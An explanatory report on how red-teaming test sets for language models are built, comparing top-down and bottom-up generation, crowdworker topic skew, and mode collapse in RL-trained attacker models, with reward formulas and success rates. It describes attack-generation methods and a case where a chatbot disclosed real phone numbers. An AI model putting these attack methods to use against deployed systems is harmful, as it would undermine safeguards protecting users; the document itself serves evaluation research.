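# Top-down and bottom-up generation of red-teaming test cases, and the under-testing of rare risk categories

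## What are top-down and bottom-up test generation, and what is the long tail?

Red teaming means probing an AI model with inputs meant to elicit harmful or unwanted behaviour. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Testers send it requests that a malicious, careless or distressed user might send, read the replies, and report failures to the developers, who can retrain the model or add filters. Each request is a test case, whether it is a single prompt or the opening of a longer conversation.

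According to the survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the term "red team" comes from US war games of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet Union against a blue team that played the United States. Computer security later adopted the idea. The term is loosely defined in AI; for example, the 2023 US executive order on AI defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", without specifying which flaws to look for or who should look. The survey examined six exercises at AI companies and a hacker convention, and found three kinds of red team: hand-picked experts, crowds, and language models set to attack other models. Most of the exercises had a broad threat model (the stated set of harms, attackers and settings that a test is meant to cover), often little more than "harmful" behaviour in general.

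Red teaming differs in principle from running a benchmark. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary evaluation to running a piece of software's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. In practice the two overlap, because testers save their prompts and other people reuse them as a fixed test set. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who work with such sets, of whom twelve had built their own and ten had reused somebody else's. Anyone who reuses a set also takes over its choice of subjects, and good results on it are no evidence about the subjects it leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific review, warns that even a red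 team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

### Harm taxonomies and attack success rates

Describing which subjects a test set contains requires a list of subjects. A harm taxonomy is a structured list of harm categories, often with several levels from broad to specific. For example, in the taxonomy from *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), privacy contains online tracking, which contains data brokers.

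There is no official taxonomy of risks. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, describes some taxonomies that start from company rules (one group of researchers took 11 categories from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit) and others that start from types of harm. Taxonomies also differ a lot in their level of detail. An influential early one had six broad areas, while a later one that expanded on it had five areas, 12 types and 61 specific harms. So two researchers can sort the same prompts and disagree about which categories are large and which are nearly empty.

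The usual score in red teaming is the attack success rate, the share of test cases that draw a harmful response. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula:

ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

Here D is the test set, |D| is the number of test cases in it, and I(Qᵢ) equals 1 if the model complies with the adversarial query Qᵢ and 0 if it does not. Determining whether the model complied is difficult. Some studies search the reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", while others ask a second language model to judge. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a judge model that scored each reply on a ten-point scale, and they counted six or more as a success. They acknowledge that a different judge could have produced completely different rates, and they treat their rates as a rough guide to where harm turns up. Comparing rates from two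 studies with different judges is therefore risky.

There is a second problem, and it would remain even with a perfect judge. One can rewrite the overall rate as a weighted average of the rates in the separate categories:

ASR = Σ (n_c / N) × ASR_c

where n_c is the number of test cases in category c, N is the total, and ASR_c is the success rate within that category. The weights are simply the categories' shares of the test set. If a category holds half the prompts, it supplies half the weight of the score, whether or not anyone intended that.

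### Prompts first or categories first

Those shares depend on the order of work. In bottom-up generation, people or programs write or collect prompts first and assign them to harm categories afterwards. For example, a team might ask writers to make the model misbehave, then sort whatever they send. In top-down generation, the team first sets a taxonomy and decides how many test cases each category should get, then produces prompts for each one.

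In practice, a top-down team decides at the start how many test cases each category will have, while a bottom-up team learns this at the end, and the numbers reflect what its writers happened to think of. The two approaches also differ in what a team can say about coverage, meaning how much of a stated set of harms a test set probes, and with how many test cases for each harm. Some practitioners use the word more broadly. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues wanted to cover the whole space of possible queries, which nobody can count. With a taxonomy, a team can at least calculate what fraction of the listed harms it has tested, though the list includes only the harms its makers thought of.

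The distinction is recent, and its meaning has shifted slightly over time. An early statement appears in the limitations section of *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a chatbot. The researchers called their analysis bottom-up: "we first collect the data, then attempt to characterize the attack surface". The alternative they named was to start from a taxonomy of attack types and explicitly ask the red team to follow it. They suspected a mixture might be best, since people may discover attacks that no taxonomy lists yet. Their evidence was that reviewers who later tagged a sample of the conversations often chose "Other".

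Strictly, that remark is about what the researchers did with the prompts once they had them. Two years later, Verma and colleagues restated it as a choice between two ways of running the whole exercise. In their version, bottom-up attackers attack first and someone characterises the results later, while top-down attackers receive a taxonomy and concentrate on the kind of attack that suits their expertise. They too favour a hybrid. But their own taxonomy classifies attacks by the access an attacker needs, from typing into a chat window to tampering with training data, rather than by harm. Readers therefore need to know what a taxonomy classifies as well as whether the testing is top-down. Attack vectors, or styles of asking such as role play, are also distinct from harms. Testers can phrase a request about almost any harm as role play, so they can vary the style separately.

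Zhang and colleagues applied the distinction to test cases and harm categories. In a footnote, they define bottom-up as "creating prompts first and then annotating their categories". This is the clearest version because it depends only on the order of two steps. They also claim that bottom-up collections are uneven and that some categories in the long tail get too little testing.

(The words have an unrelated use in research on how to build taxonomies. There, as *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain* (2026) explains, top-down means expanding an existing seed taxonomy and bottom-up means inducing one from a body of text. A team could perfectly well induce a taxonomy from user complaints and then generate tests from it top-down.)

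### Who writes is a separate question

"Top-down" and "bottom-up" describe the order of the steps, and both people and machines have written test cases in each order. It is easy to confuse "bottom-up" with "written by people" and "top-down" with "automated". Zhang and colleagues' appendix invites this confusion by describing human annotation and machine-generated cases together as the bottom-up approach, even though their own top-down test cases also come from a machine.

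- People, bottom-up: the crowdworkers of Ganguli and colleagues got a short list of example topics and otherwise chose their own, and reviewers added topic tags to a sample later.
- People, top-down: Andy Zou and colleagues ran a public competition in 2025 with at least a thousand participants attacking AI agents. The instructions, as Feffer and colleagues describe them in their 2026 review, set five categories of behaviour for the participants to elicit.
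- A model, bottom-up: Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022 trained one language model to attack another by reinforcement learning, rewarding it according to the scores of a classifier that detects harmful content. No taxonomy told the attacker what to ask about.
- A model, top-down: Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, write about 128,000 questions spread across the entries of their taxonomy.

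The 2026 review gives some idea of how common each arrangement is. Feffer and colleagues collected 228 red-teaming works, 38 manual and 190 automated. Among the manual exercises they sorted by target, five were open-ended and 21 named specific categories of harm. For automated methods, they recorded whether the user can state the harm or the system infers it from example data or a classifier's feedback, as in the work of Perez and colleagues.

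Not all of the 21 covered risks systematically. One, an exercise at an academic medical centre, focused on copyright. Naming a harm in advance means choosing the category before writing the prompt, but a team learns about the neglected categories in a taxonomy only if it works through the whole taxonomy. Still, the count suggests that only a minority of human red teams, at least among those that publish, now let testers write prompts with no assigned category.

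### The long tail in an invented collection

The long tail is the many categories that each hold only a small share of the prompts in a collection. An invented example shows how quickly the shares can fall. Suppose a team has gathered 1,000 prompts bottom-up and sorted them into 50 categories, and suppose that each category's share is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second-largest category is then half the size of the largest, the third a third of its size, and so on. (Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. Real prompt collections need not.)

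The fractions 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50 add up to about 4.50, so the category at rank r holds about 1,000 / (4.50 × r) prompts.

| Rank of category | Prompts (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 222 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 3 | 74 |
| 4 | 56 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 22 |
| 25 | 9 |
| 50 | 4 |

The five largest categories hold about 508 prompts, half of the collection. The 25 smallest hold about 152 in total, and 28 of the 50 categories have fewer than ten prompts each. A class-balanced set, which has the same number of test cases in every category, would have 20 in each.

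Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to every prompt in the ten smallest categories and to no others. Those categories hold about 49 prompts, so the attack success rate is 4.9%. On a class-balanced set, the same model would score 20%. Both figures are correct, but they weight the categories differently. A reader who sees only the first could easily conclude that the model has a slight, general weakness, when it fails completely on a fifth of the categories.

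The example also shows how much the tail depends on the taxonomy. If the team merged the ten smallest categories into one, that category would have 49 prompts and rank fifth, even though the prompts were the same. Saying that a harm is in the long tail therefore means little unless we know how finely the taxonomy divides similar harms.

### Three meanings of "rare"

So far, "rare" has meant that a category has few prompts in the test set. People also call a category rare when few users ask about it, or when it contributes little to the total harm a model does. These are three different distributions, and a category can be common in one and rare in another.

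The first is the distribution of test cases, which the testers produce and can change. The second is the distribution of real requests; a category's share of those is its prevalence. Questions that call for medical or legal advice, for instance, could be common in daily use and still scarce in a collection whose writers had orders to make a chatbot offensive. The third distribution weights harm by severity. A simple way to write a category's contribution is

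harm_c = p_c × f_c × s_c

with p_c for prevalence, f_c for the chance that the model answers such a request harmfully, and s_c for the damage a typical harmful answer does. (The attack success rate is only a stand-in for f_c, since adversarial prompts are harder on a model than ordinary ones.)

Suppose that out of a million requests, 10,000 seek insults and 10 seek help with a weapon that could kill many people. If the model fails at the same rate on both, and each weapons failure does 10,000 times as much damage, then the weapons category causes ten times as much total harm despite being a thousand times rarer. These figures don't determine how many prompts a test set has for either category, which could be 222 or 4.

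Writers on the subject do not always distinguish rarity in use from rarity in test sets. Zhang and colleagues begin with the "long-tail nature of LLM safety issues" and the edge cases that arise in practical applications, but the unevenness they go on to document is in test sets. The two may well be related, though finding few prompts about some harm in a collection does not show how often users ask about it. Some designers look beyond the test set when they choose what to include. For example, Lin and colleagues mention a benchmark whose makers picked five harm areas by severity and prevalence.

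Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also combines severity and frequency in the phrase "rare, catastrophic" harms. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. "Rare" here means that the harm seldom occurs, so balancing the number of prompts across categories would not solve the problem. A class-balanced set of 1,000 prompts in 50 categories has only 20 prompts per category, and 20 prompts will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 attempts.

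## Why do people who write prompts freely concentrate on a few harms?

The crowdworker study by Ganguli and colleagues is the best-documented case of what people write when nobody assigns them a harm. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 people in the United States produced 38,961 attacks, each a short conversation with a chatbot. The researchers recruited 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. They published the conversations and described their instructions and pay in detail, so readers can look for both the skew and its causes.

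The researchers told workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a brief list of example topics. They also asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Before starting, each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. The conversation ran for about four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each set had five conversations, typically on different topics, and workers could do more sets.

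The researchers did not define "harmful" or require workers to write about any particular harm. They encouraged workers to choose topics within their own risk tolerance, so workers could avoid any they expected to find upsetting.

### What the crowdworkers wrote about

To see which subjects workers had chosen, the team drew a random sample of 1,000 attacks. Half were on a model with safety training, and half were on a model whose only safeguard was a prompt containing examples of good behaviour. Three reviewers read each transcript, and each reviewer could attach up to two of 20 topic tags. The five most common tags were:

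- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying or cheating
- bullying and harassment

The less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse.

Discrimination, hate speech and bullying overlap so much that a coarser taxonomy could merge them into one very large category. "Other" was also a common tag, so the 20 topics did not cover everything. The team based the list partly on existing taxonomies and content moderation rules, and partly on reading the 100 most harmful conversations, so it probably suits what workers wrote about better than what they left out. Reviewers could also preview a transcript and skip it, which may have left fewer transcripts on the most distressing topics in the tagged sample.

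Some kinds of attack were missing altogether. The researchers saw no attack that asked for a harmful program, even though the models' training data included Python code. From informal testing among their own staff, they also knew of successful attacks that no worker had tried, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character. Only the first of these is a gap in subject matter, because role play is a method of attack.

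Differences in attack success don't explain well why workers kept to a few harms. Hate speech and offensive language was among the most common tags, yet attempts to draw out offensive language seemed to succeed less often than requests for advice on committing violence. Among the five most common tags, non-violent unethical behaviour had a relatively high success rate, which the researchers thought might be because those attacks were subtler.

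### Instructions and example topics

The wording of the instructions is an obvious possible cause. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers for "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and two of those three adjectives describe rude speech. A worker who took the wording literally would try insults before fraud or privacy. The list of example topics may have had a similar effect, since people often stay close to an example. But the study did not compare workers who saw the list with workers who didn't, so the list's influence is only an inference.

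Other experiments have shown that changing the task changes what people write. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked workers to write offensive messages in two versions of a task. The ordinary version had no further requirement. In the adversarial version, workers had to write a message that they considered offensive but an automatic filter would accept. The researchers then sorted 100 offensive messages from each version into classes, and could put a message in more than one class.

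| Type of offence | Ordinary task | Adversarial task |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying | 60% | 28% |
| Against a protected class | 16% | 25% |
| Against another group | 18% | 16% |
| Sexual | 8% | 14% |
| Violent | 10% | 15% |

With 100 messages per version, chance could explain any one of the smaller differences, but it is very unlikely to explain the fall in bullying. Most workers wrote a personal insult when they had no filter to beat, and their messages became more varied when the filter caught the easy insults. This is good evidence that much of the skew comes from the task rather than from the writers' fixed interests. However, all five classes are kinds of offensive language, so the experiment doesn't show whether workers would also have moved on to other harms.

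In the second human collection, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Facebook's AI lab had Mechanical Turk workers goad chatbots into unsafe replies in 5,784 conversations of about 14 messages each. Workers saw four types of offensive language to aim for: hate speech, personal attacks, profanity, and other offensiveness. These types form a small taxonomy, but the task description mentions no quota for each. In the workers' own messages, hate speech and the less explicit "other" type were more common than personal attacks and profanity.

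None of the four types obviously covers privacy, fraud or dangerous advice. Ganguli and colleagues thought their own data contained a wider range of attacks than this earlier set, partly because they had collected more data, but they had not measured the difference. If they are right, the wider range is consistent with their broader brief, but the two studies also differ in chatbot, conversation length and size.

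Xu and colleagues also tried two versions of their instructions. The newer one told workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics rather than use obvious profanity. In a logistic regression, the newer version was associated with about 30% lower odds that the worker's own message was offensive (coefficient −0.36, e^−0.36 ≈ 0.70). It also roughly doubled the odds that the worker would mark the bot's reply as unsafe, though independent raters' labels showed a smaller rise of about 21%. A sentence or two of guidance therefore changed how people wrote, but the regression did not measure the spread of topics.

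In the most recent experiment on instructions, Feffer and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of human writers. They took the instructions from five human exercises, including those of Ganguli and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, and rewrote them into 45 versions, each naming a particular harm at one of three levels of detail. The model followed these versions to produce 22,500 attacks. Changing the named area of harm typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that coverage is "a design decision" rather than something a team discovers.

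That conclusion is sensible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The researchers told the attacker which harm to pursue and measured how often it succeeded, rather than letting it choose freely and counting its choices. They hope the work will lead to studies with human participants, which could count the harms people choose on their own.

### Harms that come to mind first

People who are free to choose a harm to write about have to think of one first, and familiar harms come to mind more easily. Almost everyone has encountered insults and prejudice, but far fewer people have thought about what a data broker could do with a chatbot. This explanation, which psychologists would call salience, fits the tags well, but nobody in the Anthropic study asked workers why they chose their topics. The wording of the instructions also steered workers toward familiar harms, so we cannot separate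 its effect from that of salience using the data.

One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues filled most of a test set with requests for help with illegal acts, calling these the "most important and most straightforward". The practitioner also included some questions about fake celebrity news but considered them less severe. A team can defend giving more tests to severe harms, but not to harms that are merely straightforward to test, because ease of writing has nothing to do with risk.

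This practitioner thought first of crime, while many of the crowdworkers apparently thought first of prejudice and insults. Different groups seem to find different harms obvious, so combining a few groups could help. But a harm that is obvious to none of the groups will still be missing, and nobody will notice the gap by reading the prompts.

Time probably matters as well. Among the red-teaming exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, engagements ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Somebody with half an hour may never get past their first few ideas, though this is a guess, because none of these studies tracked whether people's topics became more varied with time. In the Facebook data, workers' approach narrowed with experience. The odds that a worker's own message was offensive rose by about 8% with each further conversation, even after the researchers adjusted for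 how many conversations the worker eventually did.

The bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, but to only 12.9% of safe ones. Workers therefore got better results from being rude, and they seem to have learned to do so. With a model that rarely replies offensively to insults, the same learning might push people toward other kinds of messages.

### Pay and prolific workers

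Mechanical Turk workers in the Anthropic study earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The researchers found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which would earn them $15 to $19. Three sets would earn them $22.50 to $28.50. Because they were paid per set, workers who spent extra time thinking of an unusual harm would earn less per hour than if they repeated a familiar one.

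Some workers wrote attacks more quickly by filling in a template that asked for an insulting term for some target, beginning with some letter. With 20 targets and 26 letters, such a template yields 520 conversations, probably all with the same one or two tags. Ganguli and colleagues saw these templates directly but did not report how many attacks came from them. They attribute the practice to workers' incentive to complete more tasks in less time, though this link to pay is their interpretation.

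There is a comparison in the data that could test it. The 17 Upwork workers earned $20 an hour regardless of how many sets they finished, and the published data mark which site each worker came from. If pay by the set causes repetition, the Upwork conversations should be more varied. The researchers used the site as a control when they analysed attack success, but they did not report a comparison of topics. With only 17 people on one side, such a comparison would be weak anyway. (Specialists in online safety had advised the team to pay for time and avoid quotas, because quotas add to workers' stress. The team followed this advice for the reviewers who tagged transcripts.)

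The study found that about 80% of attacks came from about 15% of the workers, or roughly 50 people. That averages about 620 attacks for each of those 50, which is some 60 hours of work at two sets an hour, and about 28 for each of the others. Two prolific workers with the same favourite subject could therefore noticeably affect the whole collection. For example, one cluster held 916 attempts to obtain personal information such as addresses. Two people who each wrote the average number of attacks for the busiest 50 could have produced the whole cluster.

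We don't know whether anything like that happened. Ganguli and colleagues checked that prolific workers did not distort their main results about which models were hardest to attack, but they did not report how topics varied from worker to worker. The published data identify each worker by an anonymous number, so another team could count how many people wrote prompts on each topic. I expect that count to be more informative about a rare category than the number of prompts, since thirty prompts by one person may contain only one idea.

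Workers who find a working trick early also tend to stay, and they then write much of the data. Xu and colleagues looked only at each worker's first conversation and found that the odds of an unsafe reply were about 10% higher for each further conversation the worker went on to complete. The researchers welcomed this because it makes collection more efficient, but it may reduce coverage, since the workers who left could be the ones trying more difficult or less familiar subjects.

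### Missing expertise

The lack of code attacks is the clearest sign that workers' knowledge limited what they wrote. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that more domain experts might have produced such attacks, but they could not test this because they did not know what expertise their workers had. Another possible explanation is that many workers did not know a chatbot could write programs, since they finished months before ChatGPT came out. Workers today would probably think to try such attacks.

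People without expertise can still ask about dangerous subjects they have heard of. Some workers requested instructions for making explosives or illegal drugs, but they may not have had the knowledge of weapons or chemistry needed to judge the answers. Expertise therefore matters both for thinking of obscure harms and for recognising harmful answers.

Ganguli and colleagues also mention the red team for DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which was made up of experts chosen for particular fields. That team's categories included copyright and trademarks, which the crowdworker study did not uncover or consider. This suggests that experts may cover harms that crowdworkers miss, but copyright is also a more obvious worry with an image generator than with a chatbot, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

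Researchers who build test sets can have the same blind spots. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, all of whom had a background in computer science. None reported working with experts from other fields specifically on red teaming. One said that judging an answer about poison gas requires a professional.

### Avoiding distressing topics

Several of the less common tags, such as child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation, cover subjects that many people would rather not write about. The researchers explicitly allowed workers to avoid them, and some probably did, but the study has no record of what people decided not to write. Avoidance cannot be the whole explanation, because violence was among the most common topics.

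Workers said they enjoyed the task. The more detailed survey of feelings covered the reviewers and had only 49 responses from 15 people. Their average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. These results come from people who could skip transcripts, so they are weak evidence of how people would feel if they had to work through every category.

Other red teamers have had much worse experiences. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) contrasts the Anthropic results with reports of persistent guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red teamers. Part of the strain comes from the role, since a tester may have to write as an abuser would. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends that teams let people disengage when they need to.

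There are good reasons to let writers choose their subjects, even if this produces fewer tests on the worst ones. A team that wants those tests has to arrange them deliberately. Microsoft, for example, ran an exercise on how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, and is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing such harms.

### Who gets recruited

People also draw ideas from their own lives, so it matters who the writers are. In the Anthropic study, 115 of the 324 workers filled in a demographic survey. Of these, 94 described themselves as White (81.7%), ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic. Nobody was under 25, and only two were 65 or older. About 64% had at least a college degree, roughly twice the share in the US population figures the researchers cite. The numbers of men and women were almost equal, and 106 respondents reported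 no disability.

Almost two-thirds of the workers did not answer the survey, so the whole group could have differed from those who did. The researchers collected the answers anonymously, so they could not check whether, for example, older workers chose different topics from younger ones. The table therefore describes who might have been missing, and any effect on the choice of harms remains an inference. All the workers lived in one country, and the researchers cannot tell from the survey what that left out.

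People who write prompts freely may leave out harms they have not experienced. In the South Korean study *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants tested models for prejudice against groups they belonged to, adapting ready-made prompt templates to their own experiences of discrimination. One participant, a private tutor who had attended a *jibangdae* (a university outside the capital region), wrote a scenario about a parent who looks down on such graduates. A crowdworker outside South Korea would be unlikely to think of that. But the researchers had already set the general subject, so the study shows that experience supplies detail, not that these people would have chosen the subject unprompted.

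The people running a project can narrow the range of harms further by cutting those they don't recognise. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about a test set on stigmas. The team gathered candidate stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only the ones that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

### The case for loose instructions

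Ganguli and colleagues knew they could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they "erred on the side of being less prescriptive" to encourage creativity, and they admitted that the right balance was unclear. Research on creativity partly supports this choice. Feffer and colleagues cite work going back to 1957 in which people came up with more creative ideas when told to be creative, although later studies found that the effect depends on the task and the rest of the instructions.

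The open task did turn up things the researchers had not expected. When they plotted all the conversations by similarity, they found a small cluster of clever, subtle attempts to get misinformation and another about animal abuse.

How much this proves depends on whether free writing uncovered a new harm or a new way of asking about a known one. Misinformation was already a known category, and the DALL·E 2 red team had reported it too. The workers' approach to it surprised the researchers. That discovery is valuable, but a team could also have made it by assigning misinformation and leaving the style open. Animal abuse is a better example of a subject that a list might omit. Both clusters were large enough to show that a problem exists, but too small to estimate how often a model fails.

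One practitioner in the interviews fixed 22 categories before testing began. Another collected real users' attempts to trick a chatbot and then sorted them into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that categories fixed in advance can leave out unexpected harms, while categories made afterwards depend heavily on the sorter's judgement.

Organisers can also widen the range of harms without naming topics. In the experiment by Dinan and colleagues, the share of bullying fell by more than half once a filter blocked the easy insults, and workers still chose their own words and targets. Organisers testing chatbots might similarly refuse to pay for topics that other workers have already covered many times. Workers could still write attacks the researchers hadn't expected, but they would no longer be paid for repeating common ones.

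## Why do model-written and reused prompt sets inherit or worsen the skew?

Model-written prompts can be spread unevenly across harms even though language models, unlike crowdworkers, don't find some subjects distressing and aren't paid by the set. Without a taxonomy, a model has to get its subjects from its training text, its instructions, any example prompts, or the classifier that scores its attempts. Each of these can be skewed, and training the model to succeed usually makes the skew worse.

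### Four ways to generate prompts without a taxonomy

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared four methods of generating attacks in the same setting. They attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and also used Gopher to write the attacks. The attacking model wrote a question, the chatbot replied, and a classifier estimated the probability that the reply was offensive.

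The classifier already introduced one skew, because the researchers trained it on conversations that Xu and colleagues collected at Facebook. The crowdworkers in those conversations tried to elicit four types of offensive language. An attacker that learns from such a classifier is rewarded for provoking an insult but not for drawing out politely worded bad medical advice.

The simplest method, zero-shot generation, used no examples. The researchers gave Gopher the line "List of questions to ask someone:" and let it continue the list until they had half a million different questions. Most were small talk about work, school, family, romance and hobbies, presumably because similar lists on the internet are full of it. The chatbot still replied offensively to 18,444 of the questions.

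For few-shot generation, the researchers added five of these questions to the instructions as seed prompts, which are existing prompts that a model uses as examples to write new ones. They picked the questions at random but favoured successful ones by giving each a weight of e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's score for the reply and T was 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1.

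The supervised method trained the attacking model to imitate questions that had drawn offensive replies. It made only one pass through the data, to preserve some variety in the questions.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. They started from the supervised model and set the reward at −log(1 − r), which keeps rising as the classifier becomes more certain. They also penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, and tried three penalty weights. The table compares the results with the opening questions that crowdworkers wrote for Xu and colleagues.

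| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher = more repetitive) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement, penalty 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement, penalty 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement, penalty 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

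Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with its closest match among 1,000 others. Every gain in success came with more repetition by both measures of variety. In the most successful run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", usually asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, so the 42.3% success rate largely measures one weakness.

### How rewarding success narrows the output

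This is an example of mode collapse, the tendency of a trained prompt generator to repeat a few successful patterns. A simplified calculation shows how fast it can happen. Suppose that 1% of a model's questions use a trick that works 40% of the time, while its other questions work 4% of the time. If we train the model to imitate only its successes, the trick's new share is

p′ = 0.40p / (0.40p + 0.04(1 − p))

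where p is the old share. Each round multiplies the odds of the trick by ten, so its share goes from 1% to about 9%, then 50%, then 91%. The attack success rate rises from 4.4% to about 37% although the chatbot hasn't changed at all. Meanwhile, every other subject shrinks to about a eleventh of its former share. A topic that used to appear once in 1,000 questions now appears about once in 11,000.

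The penalty for drifting slows this down. In an idealised version of the training, the final probability of a question x is proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(R(x) × (1 − α) / α)

where π₀(x) is its probability under the starting model, R(x) is its average reward, and α is the weight of the penalty. Take two questions that were equally likely at the start and whose rewards differ by 2. With α at 0.4, the better question ends up e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other. With α at 0.3, it ends up about 106 times as likely. Actual training only approximates the formula, but it helps explain why a small cut in the penalty cost Perez and colleagues so much variety.

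They recognised that a biased model would write more about some topics than others, and their main remedy was to generate a large number of questions. This doesn't help with topics that the model practically never raises. If a topic has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming up in each question, half a million questions should include about five on it, but after three rounds of training like those in the example, the expected number would be below one.

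Perez and colleagues' other remedy was to name the topic. When they changed the opening line to request questions asking for a person's phone number, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number. Some were real numbers that the chatbot gave out in the wrong context, including a hospital's. This is top-down generation with a single category, and it took only one sentence, but the researchers had to think of phone numbers first.

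Model-written sets can be less repetitive than human ones. When Perez and colleagues repeated the zero-shot and few-shot methods with a smaller version of Gopher, its questions had a Self-BLEU of about 33, which means they overlapped with one another less than the crowdworkers' did. The automated attacks also found things that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the crowdworkers' conversations.

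The same experiment shows why a diversity score can be misleading. As the researchers favoured successful examples more strongly, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, but Self-BLEU rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. The subject matter or tone must have changed a great deal while the wording stayed about as varied.

### Mode collapse in recent models

Newer models and training methods have not removed the problem. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model in alternation, rewarding the attacker only for success. In three runs, the variety of the attacker's attacks fell to 63%, 61% and 63% of the starting level, while its first-attempt success rate rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points.

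Tava measured variety as the average distance between attacks on the same request, using numerical representations of their meaning. The requests came from a fixed list, so the attacker could not drop a harm that was hard to elicit and could only narrow the ways it asked. A fixed list therefore keeps the range of subjects from shrinking, but not the range of attack vectors within each subject.

In two runs, the variety of attacks rose well above its starting level before it fell, and no run met the study's criterion for reduced diversity at the first two checks. Someone who stopped early might have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

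A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause of the drop in attack variety. After twelve rounds of attacker training, variety had fallen to 50% of its starting level when the defender stayed fixed, but only to 89% when the defender also learned. This counts against the explanation that the defender learned to refuse most attacks and left the attacker with only a few that worked. A defender that learns to block a trick probably forces the attacker to look for another.

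Attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. This fits the simple calculation above, in which a small advantage for one pattern compounds. Tava ran each condition only once and does not claim to have established a single cause.

### Rewarding novelty

If success is the only thing that earns a reward, an obvious remedy is to reward something else as well. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for novelty. The idea comes from research on exploration, where a program gets a bonus for reaching states it has not visited before. Their attacker tries to maximise the average of

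R(y) − β·KL − λ_E log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

R(y) is the classifier's score for the reply y, and KL is the penalty for drifting, with weight β. The next term, an entropy bonus, rewards the attacker for making its choice of prompt x less predictable. B₁ and B₂ are the novelty rewards. B₁ falls when a prompt shares many word sequences with the attacker's earlier prompts, and B₂ falls when its meaning, measured by sentence embeddings, is close to theirs. Each λ is the weight on its term.

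The novelty rewards differ from simple randomness because they depend on a memory of past prompts. An attacker that chooses at random among the same ten successful prompts can remain fairly unpredictable without ever trying a new one. The novelty rewards shrink each time the attacker repeats a prompt, so an untried prompt eventually brings a higher reward. In the experiments, neither the entropy bonus alone nor more random sampling added much variety. The novelty rewards added much more, and the attacker remained at least as successful as one trained without them.

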